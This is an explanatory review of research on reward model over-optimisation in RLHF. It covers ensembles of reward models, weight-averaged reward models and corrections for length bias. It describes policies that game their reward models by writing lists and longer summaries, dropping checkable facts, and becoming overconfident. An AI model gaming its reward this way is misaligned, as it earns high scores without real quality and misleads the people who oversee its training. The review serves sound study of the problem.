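Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data. They optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, both scores improved but diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

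As with a gold model, the gap reveals errors specific to the first model but not errors that both models make. Eisenstein and colleagues think the gap may understate the problem because the two reward models came from language models pretrained on the same text.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members shows where the ensemble is wrong. Each member was a full copy of a language model with 417 million parameters and its own randomly initialised output layer. Each was trained on its own random half of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries.

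They first used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which pairs to label. They picked the pair with the most disagreement from every 16 random pairs, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random pairs. Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% didn't help either, perhaps because people often disagree about such pairs, so another label adds little.

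To measure the errors directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and used it in place of the human annotators, so they knew the true preference probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but a conservative rule relies on the disagreement, which predicted error poorly.

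Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. Christiano and colleagues trained the networks in their ensembles from scratch, and choosing comparisons by disagreement helped in about three-quarters of their tasks. But pretraining also lets a reward model learn from so few comparisons. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one.

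### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of web text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

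Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for replies by a helpful assistant. In the third, the reward model predicted whether a news summary was factually consistent with the article, and it was trained on labels for single examples instead of pairs.

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one over another. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on assistant replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

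The reward models' differences appeared once the researchers optimised against them. Each 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the other models then scored its choices.

| Who scores the chosen summary | Random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
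| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Reward models with the same pretraining showed 89% of the gain, while those with different pretraining showed only 76%. About half of the detectable exaggeration therefore came from pretraining, and an ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds would not detect that half. Larger reward models did not close the gap.

Two reward models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 on 43% of prompts, while two with different pretraining did so on 26%. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less alike, especially with a weak KL penalty and different pretraining. This might be partly because the policy's responses became more similar to one another and so harder to rank.

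### How much the ensembles helped

The researchers built ensembles of five models that differed in either their pretraining seeds or their fine-tuning seeds. Reward models with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human data, judged the picks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the T5 model scored the pick higher than an ordinary summary from the same policy.

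| Rule | Different pretraining | Different fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 |

A single reward model won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds added 2 percentage points, and one with different pretraining seeds added almost 5. The mean was the best rule in both cases, though conservative rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models.

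The gains were smaller on assistant replies. Under the mean rule, the best of 32 replies won 81.6% of the time with an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining, 80.5% with one whose members differed in fine-tuning, and 77.9% with a single reward model.

Whether an ensemble does better than a single larger reward model depends on the task. On Reddit summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining won 85.0% of the time, and a single 3-billion-parameter model did as well with fewer parameters in total. On assistant replies, the ensemble won 79.2% of the time and the larger model won 77.9%.

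Choosing the best of 64 is fairly light optimisation, at most about 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning moved the policies much farther and produced clear over-optimisation. The next table gives the judge's average score for assistant replies when the reward models had 220 million parameters. Each entry is the score of a separate policy, and the KL penalty gets weaker from top to bottom.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning, mean | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
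|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

All four columns end with a decline. Different pretraining made the decline much smaller, but subtracting the standard deviation made it larger again. With different fine-tuning seeds, subtracting the standard deviation helped a little, raising the final score from 0.04 to 0.24. The theory does not obviously explain this reversal, which could be chance because each figure comes from a single setting.

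With larger reward models, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining showed no decline according to this judge. Single models still showed a decline in several cases, as did some ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The judge may have rated the results too highly, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. For the largest reward models, the researchers therefore also compared pairs of responses using PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data. They presented each pair in both orders and took the majority answer. The ensembles' results again beat those of single models. But under reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements showed more over-optimisation than the first judge's had, with win rates falling as the policy moved farther from its starting point.

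### Errors that every member shared

Average scores don't show what the policies learned to do. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' responses with the preference data and found several large changes that the ensembles had not prevented. The ensembles in these tests averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining.

About 8% of assistant responses in the preference data were in list form. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. By contrast, summaries from the policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

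One news article in the dataset helps explain the last result. It reports on four brothers charged with fraud and gives their ages, the dates of the alleged offences and the month of the trial. A summary that leaves out these details can't get them wrong, but it also tells the reader less. The reward model scored only consistency, so every member of an ensemble rewarded the same omission. Ensembles gave little benefit on this task, and different pretraining hardly mattered.

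Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, which may also explain the longer summaries. Reinforcement learning greatly amplified this slight preference. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The reward models may have learned to reward some other feature of lists, such as more separate suggestions, but the study didn't test this.

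Nobody asked people whether the lists and long summaries were worse, and some readers may like lists. The measurements show that all five reward models pushed the policy in the same direction, far beyond the outputs the annotators had judged, and that the ensemble did not flag this shift.

### Why members agree far from the data

Subtracting the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores from their mean can do little when all the models reward length by similar amounts, as in the earlier example of five reward models that add 0.48 to 0.52 points per 100 words. Suppose the five slopes are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.014. For a summary t hundred words long, the mean length bonus is 0.50t and its standard deviation is 0.014t. Subtracting one from the other leaves a bonus of 0.486t, which still rises with length. The incentive to write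 longer summaries is only about 3% weaker.

The variance grows with t², so subtracting half the variance does eventually stop the growth. The combined bonus is then

0.50t − 0.5 · 0.0002 · t²

which peaks at t = 2,500, or 250,000 words.

The members agree in this example because the data determined the slope well, but only for the lengths that annotators saw. The ensemble can therefore assign its lowest uncertainty to responses that nobody has judged.

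Different pretraining helps with features that the networks represent differently, but not with length if they all recognise it and have learned the same relationship between length and reward from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues expect other estimates of uncertainty, such as those from randomly switching off units, to have the same weakness. They recommend methods that explicitly account for how far a response is from the preference data.

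### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models is expensive, and pretraining five language models far more so. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, short for weight averaged reward models, keep only one network. They fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained network, then average their parameters:

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Here each φᵢ contains all of one model's weights. Scoring a response takes no more computation than with an ordinary reward model, but training takes M runs.

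Averaging the weights of two neural networks would normally ruin the result, because a network's internal units have no fixed order. In one network, the first unit might respond to politeness and the second to length, while the other network could have them reversed. Even if both networks gave identical scores, each of these units in the averaged network would respond to a mixture of the two features.

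A shared starting point prevents this because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so each unit roughly keeps its role. When the models differ only slightly, the averaged network's score is close to the average of their scores. The researchers also train the output layer alone before fine-tuning, since a random output layer would disturb the features in the layers below it.

The models still have to differ for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues vary the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and start the runs from different checkpoints of the same supervised training. On summaries unlike those in the training data, an averaged network was at least as accurate as its members were on average, though the gains were less than 1 percentage point.

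#### Results with noisy labels

When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, the network made by averaging weights memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble that averaged scores, and it was slightly more accurate on new kinds of summary.

A simplified two-layer network shows why. The first layer detects a feature and the second gives it a weight in the score. Suppose only one of five training runs learns to use an accidental feature that fits the wrong labels. Averaging the five scores leaves the feature with 1/5 of its effect. Averaging the parameters shrinks both the detector and its weight to 1/5, so the effect falls to 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25. A feature that all five runs learn keeps its full effect under both methods.

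The calculation also shows the limit of the method. All five runs would learn length bias, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the averaged model probably will too.

#### Results in reinforcement learning

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies to summarise Reddit posts. A policy trained for 3,500 steps against the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single model. Averaging ten models delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise peak quality, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. Quality still collapsed when the policy moved far enough from its starting point.

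Averaging the weights of two networks also gave better results than averaging two models' scores. The researchers didn't test a larger score ensemble because of the computation required, so it is unclear how weight averaging compares with the five-member ensembles in the other studies.

These experiments used human-written posts but no human labels. A large PaLM model both supplied the preferences and judged which policy was better. The 79.4% therefore shows that averaging improved the policy by that model's judgments. Whether averaging would help as much with human preferences depends on how much of the error in human labels differs between training runs.

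Weight averaging also can't combine networks with different pretraining, the kind of diversity that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, because those networks don't share a starting point. The averaged network gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Google has reportedly used weight-averaged reward models for its open Gemma models, which suggests the method is practical but doesn't show how much it improved them.

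### Correcting a shared bias directly

If every reward model favours long answers, a developer might simply subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can move the problem elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, with the reward

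r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause.

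The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to favour confident text anyway. That fits the rise in confidence. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that writes less before it answers also reasons less. The penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens might also be too strong. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

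Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true reward of every response is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting policy. For example, if one policy's short answers are careful and another's are blunt, the same length penalty would make the first policy more careful and the second more blunt, but all the test scores would be the same.

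They found a similar failure in a published correction for length, which they applied to five reward models. Across a set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias.

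Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to rule out such side effects. They advise developers to optimise at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, then measure the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the responses.

The result did not come from a test of ensembles, but it is relevant to them. If an ensemble's members share several biases, removing the most obvious one leaves the others for the policy to exploit, and the members will still agree with one another.

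### Why the simulations were more favourable

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative scoring practically eliminates over-optimisation in best-of-n, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose experiments differed in several ways, found that ensembles only reduce over-optimisation.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
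|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | a gold model, with up to 25% of labels reversed in the main tests | people |
| Differences between members | fine-tuning seed | fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 samples | 64 samples |
| Reinforcement learning | measured during a run | a full run for each KL coefficient |
| Judge | the gold model that supplied the labels | a larger reward model, and PaLM 2 |

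A lack of diversity can't explain Eisenstein and colleagues' less favourable result, because the members of their most diverse ensembles came from separately pretrained networks, while all of Coste and colleagues' members came from one. Stronger best-of-n selection can't explain it either, because Coste and colleagues selected from nearly 200 times as many responses.

The labels are a better explanation. An ensemble can cancel much of the damage from randomly reversed labels, but not the errors that come from habits annotators share. It can probably also cancel much of the overfitting from Coste and colleagues' five passes over the data, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues limited overfitting by keeping the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

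The amount of over-optimisation measured also depends on the judge. A preference for long answers counts as true quality if the gold model has it, but as an error if the human labels contain it and the judge lacks it. This fits the finding that using PaLM 2 as the judge showed more over-optimisation than using the reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues may also have optimised their policies further in the human-data experiments. They trained each policy for 20,000 reinforcement learning steps, while Coste and colleagues used 3,000 in most of their experiments. A score measured partway through a run can be lower than the best possible score at that KL divergence, so curves from the two studies are hard to compare.

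It is less clear why conservative rules helped so much in one study and hardly at all in the other. Perhaps disagreement within an ensemble helps detect errors caused by random labels but often misses errors that its members share, as Gleave and Irving's weak correlations would suggest. But Eisenstein and colleagues tested only one weight on the standard deviation and didn't test the variance penalty that worked well in the simulations.

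Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time. Researchers could deliberately bias a gold model's labels towards length and see whether the conservative rules still work. They could also train ensembles on human labels for one pass and for five, keeping the policy and judge the same.

Even the studies on human preference data relied mostly on other models to judge the final policies. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgements by prompted language models correlated well with people's, but the policies in that work hadn't been optimised this hard. PaLM 2 may also overrate lists or long summaries, as the ensemble does. Only new human comparisons, collected at several stages of optimisation, would show how much of the improvement people would notice.
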